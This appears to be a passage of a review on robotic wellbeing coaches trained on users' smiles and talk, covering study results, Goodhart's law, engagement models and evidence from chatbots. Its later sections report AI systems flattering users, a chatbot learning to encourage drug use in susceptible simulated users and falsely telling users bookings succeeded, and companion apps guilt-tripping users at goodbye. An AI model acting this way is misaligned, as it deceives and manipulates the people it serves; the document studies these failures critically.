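Jeong and colleagues placed Jibo, a tabletop robot that turns to face people, in the dormitory rooms of undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It offered seven scripted sessions of positive psychology, each about five minutes long, as well as weather forecasts, music, games and jokes. Of the 42 students who signed up, 35 finished.

Participants' average wellbeing on Ryff's scale rose from 21.3 to 26.0 out of 42. Their mood rose from 6.8 to 7.6 out of 10, and their readiness to change their behaviour to improve their wellbeing rose from 7.2 to 8.1 out of 10. The rise in wellbeing had a Cohen's d of 2.2, nearly twice that for the difference in vocabulary between children who had a storytelling robot and children who had none. The d for mood was only 0.5. It is odd that half an hour of exercises improved people's sense of purpose and self-acceptance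 so much more than their mood, which can change in an afternoon.

The researchers acknowledge that the robot's presence, or simply answering the questionnaires, could have caused the improvement. They point out that students' wellbeing usually declines over a term, which makes it less likely that the scores would have risen by themselves. But this doesn't address the other explanations, because students don't typically live with a friendly robot or have researchers taking an interest in them. The average might also have been lower if the students who dropped out had stayed.

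The study tests the common argument that rapport makes coaching work. Students who reported a stronger working alliance with the robot (agreement on goals and tasks, and a personal bond) became more ready to change. But their wellbeing did not improve more than other students'. The correlation between alliance and improvement in wellbeing was −0.25 and not significant. Jeong and colleagues suspect that the study was too short for the alliance to affect wellbeing.

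*A Robotic Companion for Psychological Well-Being* (2023), a follow-up by the same team, added comparison robots. One robot had only assistant-like skills, another also taught positive psychology like an instructor, and a third delivered the same positive psychology exercises like a supportive peer. The third, companion-like robot was the most effective at building an alliance and at improving wellbeing and readiness for change. This is better evidence that a robot's manner matters, since every group had a robot. However, the designers chose one manner for each group, so the result doesn't show that a robot should adjust its manner to each person's reactions.

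### Cues that went with improvement

Jeong and colleagues also recorded the sessions in the first study and looked for behaviour that went with greater improvement. They summarise the pattern as relaxed voices, positive expressions and physical engagement. These are some of the correlations, with signs arranged so that a positive number means more of the cue went with more improvement:

| Cue | Outcome | Correlation |
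|---|---|---|
| Head tilted down, towards the robot | Wellbeing | 0.30 |
| Less anger in the face | Wellbeing | 0.23 |
| Longer stretches of voiced speech | Wellbeing | 0.20 |
| Lower pitch | Wellbeing | 0.08 |
| More of the session spent focused | Mood | 0.37 |
| Straighter posture | Readiness to change | 0.27 |
| Right hand further from the face | Readiness to change | 0.31 |

This is the best evidence so far for using such cues as proxies for wellbeing. Less facial anger was associated with improvement on all three outcomes. The link between speech and improvement also gives some support to the Cambridge robot's reward, which counted how long people talked. If students who speak more gain more, a robot that keeps people talking might be helping them.

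The links are weak, though. A correlation of 0.30 leaves 91% of the differences in improvement unexplained, because the share of variation that two measures have in common is the square of their correlation. With 35 students, a correlation must be at least about 0.33 to be significant, and none of the correlations with wellbeing reaches that. The paper reports a p-value of 0.004 for anger and wellbeing, but with 35 people that correlation would give about 0.18. The reported p-values would make sense if the researchers had counted every session, or every turn of speech, as a separate observation, even though each student's seven sessions provide only one change in wellbeing.

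The link between focus and mood is more credible. Its p-value of 0.037 is roughly consistent with the number of students, and the link is based on observations by trained people who watched the recordings, not on software. However, the team tested many measurements, including 88 properties of the voice and 30 facial measures, against four outcomes, so some would correlate by chance.

The researchers' interpretation was also flexible. They read both a lowered head, which was associated with better wellbeing, and a raised head, which was associated with greater readiness to change, as looking towards the robot. "Positive expression" mostly meant less anger, disgust or fear. Smiling does not appear among the significant results for any outcome, which matters for a robot whose reward rises when a face looks happier.

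Even a strong correlation would not show that eliciting the cue causes the benefit. A student might sound relaxed because the exercise is helping or because exams are over, and either would improve their wellbeing. A robot could make the same student sound more relaxed by choosing easier topics, but that would not make the exercise work any better.

The correlations also compare one student with another, while a robot's reward depends on changes within one person. Even if talkative students gain more from coaching than quiet ones, a quiet student might not gain more if the robot got them to talk. To test this, researchers would have to assign some students to a robot that tries to elicit the cue and others to one that doesn't, then compare their wellbeing weeks later.

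### Encouraging remarks to older adults

In *The impact of encouraging utterances*, Xiang and Kikuchi (2026) had 18 Japanese adults aged 62 to 90 hold one conversation a week for six weeks at a community centre. Some talked to a woman they had not met before, and others talked to RoBoHoN, a humanoid robot 20 centimetres tall that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model responded to people's words within a fixed plan for each conversation, and the system did not learn from their reactions.

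The first two weeks were for getting acquainted. In each of the other four, the older person described an everyday worry, and near the end the partner encouraged them by offering either specific help or a distraction. For example, the robot offered to listen while somebody who dreaded public speaking practised. When a member of an ocarina group described a colleague who loudly criticised other people's mistakes, the robot suggested some warm soup as a distraction.

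The researchers measured emotional wellbeing with the WHO-5, a five-question scale that runs from 0 to 25:

| Partner and encouragement | People | Before | Week 2 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, specific help | 4 | 16.5 | 16.3 | 18.8 |
| Human, distraction | 4 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 17.8 |
| Robot, specific help | 5 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 19.6 |
| Robot, distraction | 5 | 18.4 | 18.2 | 19.8 |

Scores rose most among people whose robot offered specific help, but more than half of that rise came in the first two weeks, before the robot had encouraged anyone. One person accounted for 10 of the 21 points gained by the five people in that group. Without that person, people who talked to a robot gained an average of 2.0 points, the same as people who talked to a human. The group with the distracting robot started with the highest scores, so it had the least room to improve. Xiang and Kikuchi ran no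 significance tests and urge caution, which is right with groups this small.

Since all four groups improved, the conversations themselves may have helped. Many participants said they had rarely or never told anyone about these worries, often because they didn't want to be a burden. In the final interviews, 15 of the 18 said the conversations had changed their wellbeing, although eight also mentioned hobbies or community activities. The study had no comparison group without conversations, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the season or from getting out to the community centre every week.

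People's immediate ratings were a poor guide to the difference between the two kinds of encouragement, offers of help and distractions. By the last week, people rated the robot's offers of help 89 out of 100 for how encouraging they were, and its distractions 87. Six of the ten people with a robot also said that its glowing eyes made it seem attentive, but the eyes were just on during the conversation and did not respond to anyone's face or voice.

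Six weeks may also be too short to judge a robot. Xiang and Kikuchi describe a trial of Hyodol, a companion robot for older people, in which benefits appeared after three months but had disappeared by six. In separate interviews, people who had kept a Hyodol for an average of 18 months said it had become part of their daily lives. People may therefore stay attached to a robot after its measurable benefits have faded. The Cambridge team, Jeong and colleagues in their first study, and Xiang and Kikuchi all took their last measurements when their programmes ended, so none of them tested whether any improvement lasted.

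## Why a robot rewarded for momentary reactions can neglect wellbeing

The Cambridge coach is rewarded for getting people to smile and talk more, on the assumption that this also does them more good. None of the deployments tested this assumption. It may often be true, but the reward can also rise while the coachee gains nothing. This can happen in three ways that need different solutions.

The software can misread the coachee's expressions, and would probably score a nervous laugh as a happy one. It can also give too low a reward for a thoughtful response. If the robot asks about a good memory, the coachee might reflect in silence for 20 seconds, frowning slightly, before giving a short answer that means a lot to them. Both parts of the reward would fall, because the coachee said little and their face looked negative. A better detector might recognise the frown as concentration, but the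 short answer would still lower the reward.

Even when the software reads the coachee correctly, it may not be measuring wellbeing, and a better camera can't solve that. Someone who spends a gratitude exercise chatting about a football match may be enjoying themselves, but they aren't doing the exercise. A coachee who spends three minutes complaining about their manager will probably look less happy than usual, but enough extra talking makes up for that and raises the reward. Venting can be a relief, and a coach may need to hear it. But *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* warns that disclosure can become repetitive or maladaptive, and the formula rewards the fifth account of a grievance as much as the first.

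Finally, the program can raise its reward by changing the coachee. It might learn that compliments get smiles, and choose exercises that give it more chances to compliment the coachee. Over months, the coachee's wishes could change. Someone who came for help with procrastination might start to look forward to a friendly chat, and would then be content with a robot that never mentioned procrastination. They would look happy and say they were happy, but they might have objected if they had known at the start how the coaching would turn out. This can happen without any intention to manipulate people, because the program only has to repeat whatever tends to come before a high reward.

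### A remark that pleases and a remark that helps

The choice of reward determines what a robot does. For example, if a coachee says that a colleague ignored them in a meeting, the robot could agree that this was rude or ask whether there might be another explanation.

| Remark | Score on cues | Effect on later wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable remark | +1 | 0 |
| Useful challenge | −1 | +3 |

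A program that learns only from cues will settle on the agreeable remark, and more data will only make its preference firmer. Now suppose the designer can measure later wellbeing and gives it a share w of the total weight:

score = (1 − w) × cues + w × wellbeing

If w is the weight on wellbeing, the agreeable remark scores 1 − w and the challenge scores −(1 − w) + 3w, or 4w − 1. The challenge scores higher only when w is above 0.4. When w is 0.3, the agreeable remark scores 0.7 and the challenge 0.2; when w is 0.5, they score 0.5 and 1.

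If wellbeing gets less than 40% of the weight, this robot behaves exactly as if wellbeing counted for nothing. That threshold depends partly on how much the challenge improves wellbeing. If the improvement were only 1 point, wellbeing would need more than 67% of the weight. To choose the weight sensibly, a designer would have to know roughly how much good a challenge does, which is hard to measure.

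A reward that counts only cues penalises a useful challenge and a tactless remark alike. The tactless remark could also score −1 and leave the coachee worse off, so the example doesn't imply that robots should be tougher on people.

### Why planning ahead within a session doesn't fix this

Q-learning can credit a remark for good reactions later in the session, but it still scores those reactions only on cues. In the invented example, ignoring discounting, eight agreeable remarks total 8 points, while seven agreeable remarks and one challenge total 6. The program will choose the challenge only if it raises the scores of the other turns by more than two points in total.

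A hard question can sometimes earn the robot a reward by starting a lively conversation. But the coachee might instead go quiet, think about the question at home and make peace with a colleague days later. That would be a good result for the coaching, but the program would receive no information about it.

Training the program on wellbeing itself would give it very few scores to learn from. With three possible moves in each of eight turns, a session can follow 6,561 sequences. Even if each of the 17 employees in the Cambridge study had filled in a wellbeing questionnaire after every session, the program would have had only 68 scores. Each score would have reflected all eight moves together, along with everything else that had happened to the person that week. Pooling scores from many coachees would help, but the program would then learn what suits the average coachee, which defeats part of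 the purpose of personalisation.

Waiting longer for a more meaningful measure can also mislead the robot. Xu and colleagues describe changes in health behaviour as a long, non-linear process with frequent relapses. A coachee may therefore have a bad month after excellent coaching, and a program that attributed the bad month to its most recent actions would wrongly learn to avoid them.

Missing scores can also undo a careful choice of weights. Suppose the designer in the invented example can measure wellbeing after only one remark in eight, and the program counts missing scores as zero. The average wellbeing score for a challenge drops from 3 to 3/8, so the designer would have to give wellbeing more than 84% of the weight, instead of more than 40%, for the robot to choose the challenge. Multiplying each measured score by eight would restore the original averages but also multiply the errors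 in those scores.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem has a name from economics. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually put it more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, all of which could affect a coach:

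- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus random error, so the highest scores are partly luck. A follow-up question may score well because the coachee had just received good news.
- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Someone who talks for a minute may be more involved than someone who talks for ten seconds, but someone who talks for ten minutes may be going round in circles.
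- Causal: the measure and the goal usually rise together, but raising the measure directly does nothing for the goal.
- Adversarial: somebody with different aims exploits the measure. An employee who suspects that the company can see the robot's data has a reason to look cheerful.

The causal version is a particular concern for a reward based on speech. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates it with the length of a chatbot's answers. If longer answers tend to be better because informative answers take more words, a program that learns to favour length will produce longer answers that are no more informative. A reward for how long coachees speak could fail in the same way.

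Some proxies remain useful despite Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simplest case, in which the measure is the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, which makes very large ones extremely rare, the law is weak. If huge errors are common enough compared with huge successes, the law is strong, and among the very highest scores a higher measure goes with a worse result. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a case in which large successes are more common than large errors and pursuing the measure stays useful.

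A robot coach that pursues the highest scores will do some good if those scores mostly come from moments when an exercise works unusually well, but it may do harm if they mostly come from jokes and rants. A designer can't tell which is true from the average correlation between smiling and wellbeing.

The risk also depends on how much the robot can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a simple proxy will cause a disaster, but that some proxy improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The Cambridge network can't do much damage with its three ordinary coaching moves, and a mediocre reward might make it slightly better than chance at choosing between them. A language model that learns which sentences keep someone talking has far more ways to raise its score without helping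 that person.

This also limits what a short trial can establish. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores on the proxy accompany real quality early in training, but this link breaks down later as the system moves into unfamiliar territory. A coach's reward and its users' wellbeing could rise together for a month and then diverge.

### Engagement that people regret

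The option to leave a robot that wastes their time protects people only weakly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The host refills it, which would have been fine with salad, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

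Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side also decides whether to visit at all, and its benefit is what counts as the user's welfare. On average:

items per visit = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

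Here q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more, and p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side. The value of an item to the reflective side is v, and W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The first part of each formula covers the time the user is glad to spend, and the second covers the extra time after the reflective side has had enough.

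These invented figures use v = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsive appeal | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Some impulsive appeal | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More impulsive appeal | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As much as the user will put up with | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| No impulsive appeal, but interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same engagement, but one user gains 10 and the other gains nothing. A designer who sees only the length of visits can't tell the two users apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only the impulsive appeal of its content, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with no benefit. If the appeal increases further, the user quits, so the designer sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

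The platform in this model is trying to make users happy, not to exploit them, and it relies on their behaviour to learn what makes them happy. A university laboratory or a charity could therefore make the same mistake with a robot.

In the model, engagement can also be a good guide to benefit. If the content becomes more worthwhile, the two rise together. If its impulsive appeal and value both increase, engagement and benefit may rise together for a while before benefit starts to fall. People may well engage with a good gratitude exercise more because it is worthwhile than on impulse. Unlike a companion that sits in someone's home all day, the Cambridge coach always stops after eight turns, so it can't keep people in the room, although it can still encourage them to talk more during those turns.

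The model suggests that attendance is a weak safeguard for a coach's users. People who keep coming back are probably no worse off, as far as they can judge, but they may not be gaining much.

### Influence on what people want

The model of crisps and salad treats a person's real preferences as fixed, but coaching often tries to change them, which makes it harder to say what a good result would be. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary user, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. The assistant has succeeded by the standards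 she ends up with, but she would have been horrified by this result when she first asked for help.

Another of their examples shows how planning further ahead can make this worse. A system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. A system that plans one step ahead leaves Bob alone, while one that plans three steps ahead converts him, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than it would get by doing nothing.

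Planning further ahead can also prevent harm. Clickbait gets attention today but makes readers trust a website less later, so a program that plans further ahead will avoid it. That loss of trust eventually lowers the program's reward, whereas Bob's conversion never does. In coaching, a program that plans across weeks would lose reward if a bored person stopped coming, but not if a contented person kept coming without ever tackling the problem they came with.

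The evidence that learning systems shift preferences in this way is weaker. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users of a system that recommends content. A version that planned for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted version did the same to a lesser degree. The long-term version scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one on a measure based partly on how far each moved preferences from their natural course. But these results come from simulated users, and the researchers said that nobody had yet measured how often such manipulation happens in practice.

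Holding a robot to the coachee's original wishes would not solve the problem. If a user of a therapy chatbot starts out approving of his own unhealthy thought patterns, a system that follows his starting preferences will encourage those patterns. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose preferences count (the earlier self's, the later self's and various combinations). They find that each either leaves room for undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system can often do nothing. They also point out that influence is the main reason to have a therapy chatbot or an educational assistant.

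According to Andriella and colleagues, influence may be acceptable if it serves the person's own goals, is transparent, and leaves them free to refuse. It becomes manipulation when it works through a person's thinking or feelings mainly to benefit the system or its designer. Manipulation can be deliberate, or it can be a by-product of months of personalised interaction.

Their example from therapy and rehabilitation is a larger-scale version of the agreeable remark. A robot that maximises engagement and acceptance may stay with methods a patient finds comfortable and avoid harder ones the patient needs. The usual checks wouldn't reveal this, because designers would also use engagement to judge whether the robot was working. For manipulation, they write, "the metrics may constitute the risk". Their argument draws on published research and a series of workshops, and it concerns what the incentives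 favour; they describe no robot that has learned to avoid necessary challenge.

The same incentives can reduce a person's autonomy. A robot that steps in early and does the difficult parts makes a task go smoothly. Over time, though, the person may hand over more decisions, lose confidence and get out of practice, all of which would count as success on a measure of engagement or efficiency. Andriella and colleagues mention a care-home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal. A single case proves little, and people get attached to many comforting objects, but it shows why a user's unwillingness to part with a robot is a poor test of whether the robot is helping.

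Taking the robot away is a better test. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomised trial with 40 autistic children aged five to nine who had already used a commercial robot, Qrobot, at home. Anxiety fell significantly among children whose families kept the robot, but those whose families gave it up improved more in motivation to interact with people, understanding of emotions and empathy.

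Parents may have spent more time with their children once the robot had gone, but the researchers didn't log how families used that time. The trial also didn't test a robot that learns from a reward. Lower anxiety is a real gain in wellbeing, but other parts of the children's lives seem to have improved more without the robot. A reward based on how calm and happy a child looks would capture only the improvement in anxiety.

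### Whether a body makes the influence stronger

These arguments apply equally to a program on a screen, but Andriella and colleagues believe a physical body makes the risks greater. People may find a robot in the room harder to ignore than a screen, and may be quicker to see its behaviour as deliberate or caring. A robot can also act physically, for instance by finishing a task the person could have done. The researchers are especially concerned about robots that serve as therapists, tutors or carers, because people tend to question those roles least.

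There is decent evidence that a robot's body affects how people respond to it. Deng and colleagues reviewed 65 studies and found that people perceived physical robots more favourably than virtual ones, and that a body could improve performance on tasks. Xu and colleagues cite several experiments in which people were more likely to comply with a physical robot than with an agent that had no body.

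The findings on trust are more mixed. One study found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its on-screen version, although trust in the robot grew over later sessions. Another found no difference between a robot and a smart speaker, but people were more willing to keep using the robot after it made mistakes. In healthcare, people trusted robots more than tablets and followed the robots' instructions more. In a game with children, a physical body made little difference to most ratings.

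Compliance may be more relevant to manipulation than trust is, because someone could rate a robot and a speaker as equally trustworthy and still find it harder to say no to the robot. The results on compliance also suggest an effect of the robot's body more consistently than the results on trust do.

Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue that warning people may not protect them. They compare attachment to a robot with attachment to a film character, which people feel even though they know the character doesn't exist. They also cite experiments in which one robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script matched to their cultural background, and another got people to share intimate information by first sharing "secrets" of its own. Other robots led people to pour orange juice on a plant or take a wrong turn in an evacuation. These experiments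 show that robots can influence people but, as the paper describes them, not that a voice or a screen would have had less effect.

Berzuk and colleagues also point to a restraint that robots lack. When two people talk, each can affect the other, and this mutual vulnerability helps build trust. A robot can appear to be moved by what someone says without being open to influence as a person would be.

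If a body does strengthen a robot's influence, it strengthens good influence too. In an experiment by Leyzberg and colleagues, people learned more from a personalised tutor when it was a physical robot than when it was a voice or a figure on a screen. The choice of reward therefore matters more when a coach has a body.

### The case for paying attention to engagement

The simplest reply to these worries is that a coachee who leaves gains nothing. Meng and colleagues, whose paper's title distinguishes engagement from its benefits, still call engagement a prerequisite for any intervention with children. A robot that challenged people in every session and drove them all away would be worse than a pleasant one that occasionally helped.

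The invented example can take this into account. Suppose the coaching lasts four sessions, with one remark in each. If the robot starts with a challenge, half the coachees quit after the first session. If it starts with an agreeable remark, everyone stays, even if it challenges them later. Challenging people in every session gives an average wellbeing gain of 7.5, because everyone gains 3 in the first session and the half who stay gain another 9. One agreeable session followed by three challenging ones gives 9, and four agreeable sessions give 0.

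On these numbers, the best coach pays attention to how people react and gives up some early benefit to keep them. But a program that learns only from cues would choose four agreeable sessions, because those score 4 and the best plan scores −2. The reply is therefore a good argument for making engagement part of the reward, but not all of it.

A second reply is that rapport is part of the work of coaching. In human therapy, patients who have a stronger working alliance with their therapist tend to do better, so a robot that detects signs of a good relationship may be tracking something useful. In the Cambridge recordings, though, most of the facial movements that Spitale and colleagues link to the alliance are signs of tension or displeasure, which went with a weaker alliance. Neither of the two movements that make up a smile is among those they link to it. The students' recordings showed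 a similar pattern. Visible discomfort may therefore be more useful as a warning than a smile is as reassurance, although a useful challenge can also cause discomfort.

Flattery might also strengthen the personal bond in an alliance without improving agreement on goals and tasks. Among the students, a stronger alliance was not associated with larger gains in wellbeing.

Good human coaches also read faces, and people would rightly complain about a coach who ignored their tears. But a human coach can treat tears as information without treating them as a failure, and might change the subject, wait, or gently continue, depending on why the person is crying. The Cambridge formula scores a sadder face as worse whatever the reason.

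Human coaches have reasons to please people too, since an unhappy client may not come back, but they also hear the client's own account of the week. If a client reports that a dreaded conversation went well after an uncomfortable question in the last session, the coach can learn that the question was worth asking. The Cambridge robot's learning component would receive that report only as a facial expression and a length of time.

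## Evidence from products tuned on users' reactions

No published study appears to have followed people who use a commercial robotic coach trained on their smiles, talk or attention. The closest evidence comes from chatbots, whose developers can collect millions of reactions, and from companion robots used at home.

This evidence bears on two claims. One is that training a system on users' reactions teaches it to get reactions without helping. The other is that people who use such systems fare worse. Support for one claim isn't support for the other, because a product could be bad for people without being trained on their reactions, and training on reactions could leave people no worse off.

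### A chatbot trained to keep people talking

Chai is an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company made its chatbot more engaging. For each turn, the chatbot wrote four possible replies. A smaller model scored them, and the app sent the user the highest-scoring one.

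The scoring model had learned from millions of earlier replies. One version predicted whether the user would carry on talking. Another predicted whether the user would press a button to ask for a different reply, and a third combined the two. The company gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared them with users whose chatbot had no scoring model:

| What the scoring model looked for | Length of conversations | Users still active on day 30 |
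|---|---|---|
| The user carries on talking | +24% | +12% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +4% | +25% |
| Both | +17% | +30% |

The increases are relative, so if 10% of users normally remained after a month, a 30% increase would bring that to 13%. The abstract links the gain in retention to conversations that were up to 70% longer, but in this test the version that kept the most users lengthened conversations by only 17%. The version trained purely for longer conversations kept the fewest users of the three. Even in a product designed for entertainment, then, more momentary engagement did not always mean more continued use. The gap between 12% and 25% is only about twice its margin of error, so the true gap could be smaller.

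A coach rewarded for how long people speak is similar to the case in the first row of the table. The second row suggests that a program may learn more from signs that a reply has failed than from signs that the conversation is going well. There were also hints of this in the coaching recordings.

The company did not measure wellbeing, so nobody knows whether the longer conversations did users any good. It had already divided thousands of people between a chatbot tuned for engagement and one without that tuning, so it could have tested the main worry about robotic coaches directly by giving both groups a short questionnaire. The paper is also rough, with placeholders for some of the figures.

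Two smaller results matter for robots. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. The Cambridge coach had very little data to learn from, so its modest results are weak evidence of what the same reward would do for a company with thousands of robots. Adding a one-second delay shortened Chai's conversations by 3%. Some of the Cambridge coachees complained about slow replies, so a reward based on talking might partly measure server speed.

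### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known failure of this kind happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people by flattering or agreeing with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

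OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial individually but that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Similarly, in the invented example of the agreeable remark, the robot's behaviour flipped once wellbeing had too little weight in the reward.

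OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and sided with the users. A system that has learned to please people will tend to pass a trial that measures whether they like it. Pilots of robotic coaches often use the same kind of measure.

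In its first statement, reproduced on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This statement and a longer account both come from the company itself, and in the longer one it describes its conclusions as an early assessment. OpenAI made several changes at once and published no separate test of each, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up button.

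A thumbs-up is deliberate, so someone who notices that a chatbot is flattering them can withhold it, but they may still smile at the flattery. A robot trained on smiles could therefore be more prone to flattering users than ChatGPT was. The Cambridge coach's formula also consists entirely of reactions, so it has no separate main signal to limit their influence.

### Learning which users to exploit

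An average can hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. The main chatbot started out well behaved because its developer had given it safety training.

In one setting, users told a therapy-style chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another, the booking system failed when the chatbot tried to book a ticket. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

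The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. Short background descriptions presented these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the other 98% as independent. The chatbot learned to give the 2% harmful encouragement and continued to give everyone else sensible advice.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouragement earns +1 from them and −1 from anybody else, while good advice earns the reverse. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice averages 0.96. One that can identify the susceptible users and encourages only them averages 1. The difference is tiny, but nothing in the reward counteracts it.

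Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. It stopped the booking chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then began talking users out of travelling, which is harder to spot. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original.

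These results show what training can do if a few people would reward a chatbot for harming them, but not how many real people would, because the researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable. In early experiments with conversations of up to ten steps, planning further ahead did not make the behaviour much worse, although the researchers attribute this to unstable training.

In a coach with a separate network for each person, like the Cambridge one, the network of a coachee who rewards bad advice would learn from that coachee alone, so it would not need to identify who is susceptible. Williams and colleagues expect separate models for each user to make the problem worse.

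### Appeals to stay when people say goodbye

Some companion chatbots already say things that seem designed to keep people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye on six apps. They ran 200 of these conversations per app and checked the replies for tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss.

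The share of manipulative replies was 37% across the five apps: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.ai and 14% for Chai. Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, produced none. This fits the idea that a designer's aims affect what a chatbot does, but one wellbeing app is very little evidence. The audit also can't show where the tactics came from. The apps might have picked them up from users' reactions, from fiction, or from instructions to play a clingy character. Chai had published a method for training chatbots to prolong conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five.

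An experiment with 1,161 American adults tested whether the tactics work. People chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and sent a farewell, after which they could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. Jessie's first reply varied at random:

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
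| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| A pretence of grabbing the person's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the person hadn't answered it | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the person was leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it needed the person | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while anger led people to send more messages in response to all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had written back. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. A program that counts talking as engagement would score these replies as successes, although most of the people were trying to leave.

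This is strong evidence that a single remark can increase engagement without making the conversation more enjoyable. It applies fairly well to robots, since a robot could easily say that it has one more thing to mention. People may also find it harder to be abrupt with a robot that is looking at them, but the experiment did not test this.

In another of the team's experiments, the tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, and needy or coercive language had the strongest effect. A company that tracked whether users came back might therefore drop such language, but it would have less reason to drop the hint, which kept people longest.

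### Two month-long trials

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly gave each person text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice. They also varied the topic. Some people could talk about anything, some received impersonal subjects, and others received personal ones, including a request to reflect on what they were most grateful for, which is close to one of the Cambridge robot's exercises.

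People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with either voice were slightly less lonely at the end than those with text, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. These advantages faded among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. So the more engaging design was not clearly worse for people, and may have been a little better.

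The comparison is flawed, however, because the voice itself made people stay longer, and comparing people who spent equal time leaves out any effect of the extra minutes. Those minutes might have mattered, since people who used the chatbot most were lonelier at the end, spent less time with others and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after allowing for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a lonely month may talk to a chatbot more. The trial also had no group that used no chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better than not using one.

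People who were given personal topics to discuss ended up lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent on the chatbot. Both differences were small, and one was harmful while the other was beneficial, so they are weak evidence on whether gratitude exercises with a machine help people.

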